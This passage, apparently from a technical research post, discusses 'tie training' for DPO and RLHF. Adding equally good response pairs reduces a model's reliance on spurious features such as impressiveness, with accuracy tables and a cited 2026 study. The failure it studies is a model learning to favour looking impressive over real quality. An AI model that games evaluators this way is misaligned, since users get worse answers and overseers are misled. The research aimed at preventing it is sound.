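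| **Training data** | **Same correlation** | **No correlation** | **Reversed correlation** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Adding ties to the training data helped more than adding ordinary pairs. In a separate test with a simple neural network, accuracy when the correlation was reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

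Ties with a larger score difference, *m*, change the weights more. For a given difference in features, the change is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), so a tie with *m* = 2 changes the weights about 15 times as much as one with *m* = 0.1. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore tried choosing the ties with the largest score differences. This method and a more demanding one reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. The researchers made the ties by editing responses in ways known to change the spurious features, so in these tests those features had already been identified.

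Tie training generally doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features, as long as some tied examples differ in those features. But the theory in the post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* assumes that no combination of spurious features is perfectly correlated with any combination of causal features.

Suppose instead that quality and impressiveness match perfectly in every response the developers can collect. Two equally good responses then look equally impressive, so Δs is 0 in every tie and the model learns nothing from the ties.

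Constructed ties can still separate the two features. If Δc = Δs in all the ordinary pairs, the score difference in those pairs depends only on *a* + *b*. Adding ties in which only impressiveness differs penalizes *b*, the weight on impressiveness, so training can move all the weight to *a* without fitting the ordinary pairs any worse. Such a tie requires making one response more impressive without making it better, which breaks the perfect correlation.

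Tie training also requires knowing that the two responses are equally good. If impressiveness were what mattered, a tie would be a pair that looked equally impressive but differed in quality, and training on such ties would push *a* towards zero instead. Developers could do this by accident if evaluators judge responses by how impressive they look. The pairs they consider equal may then differ in quality, and tie training would teach the model to care less about quality.
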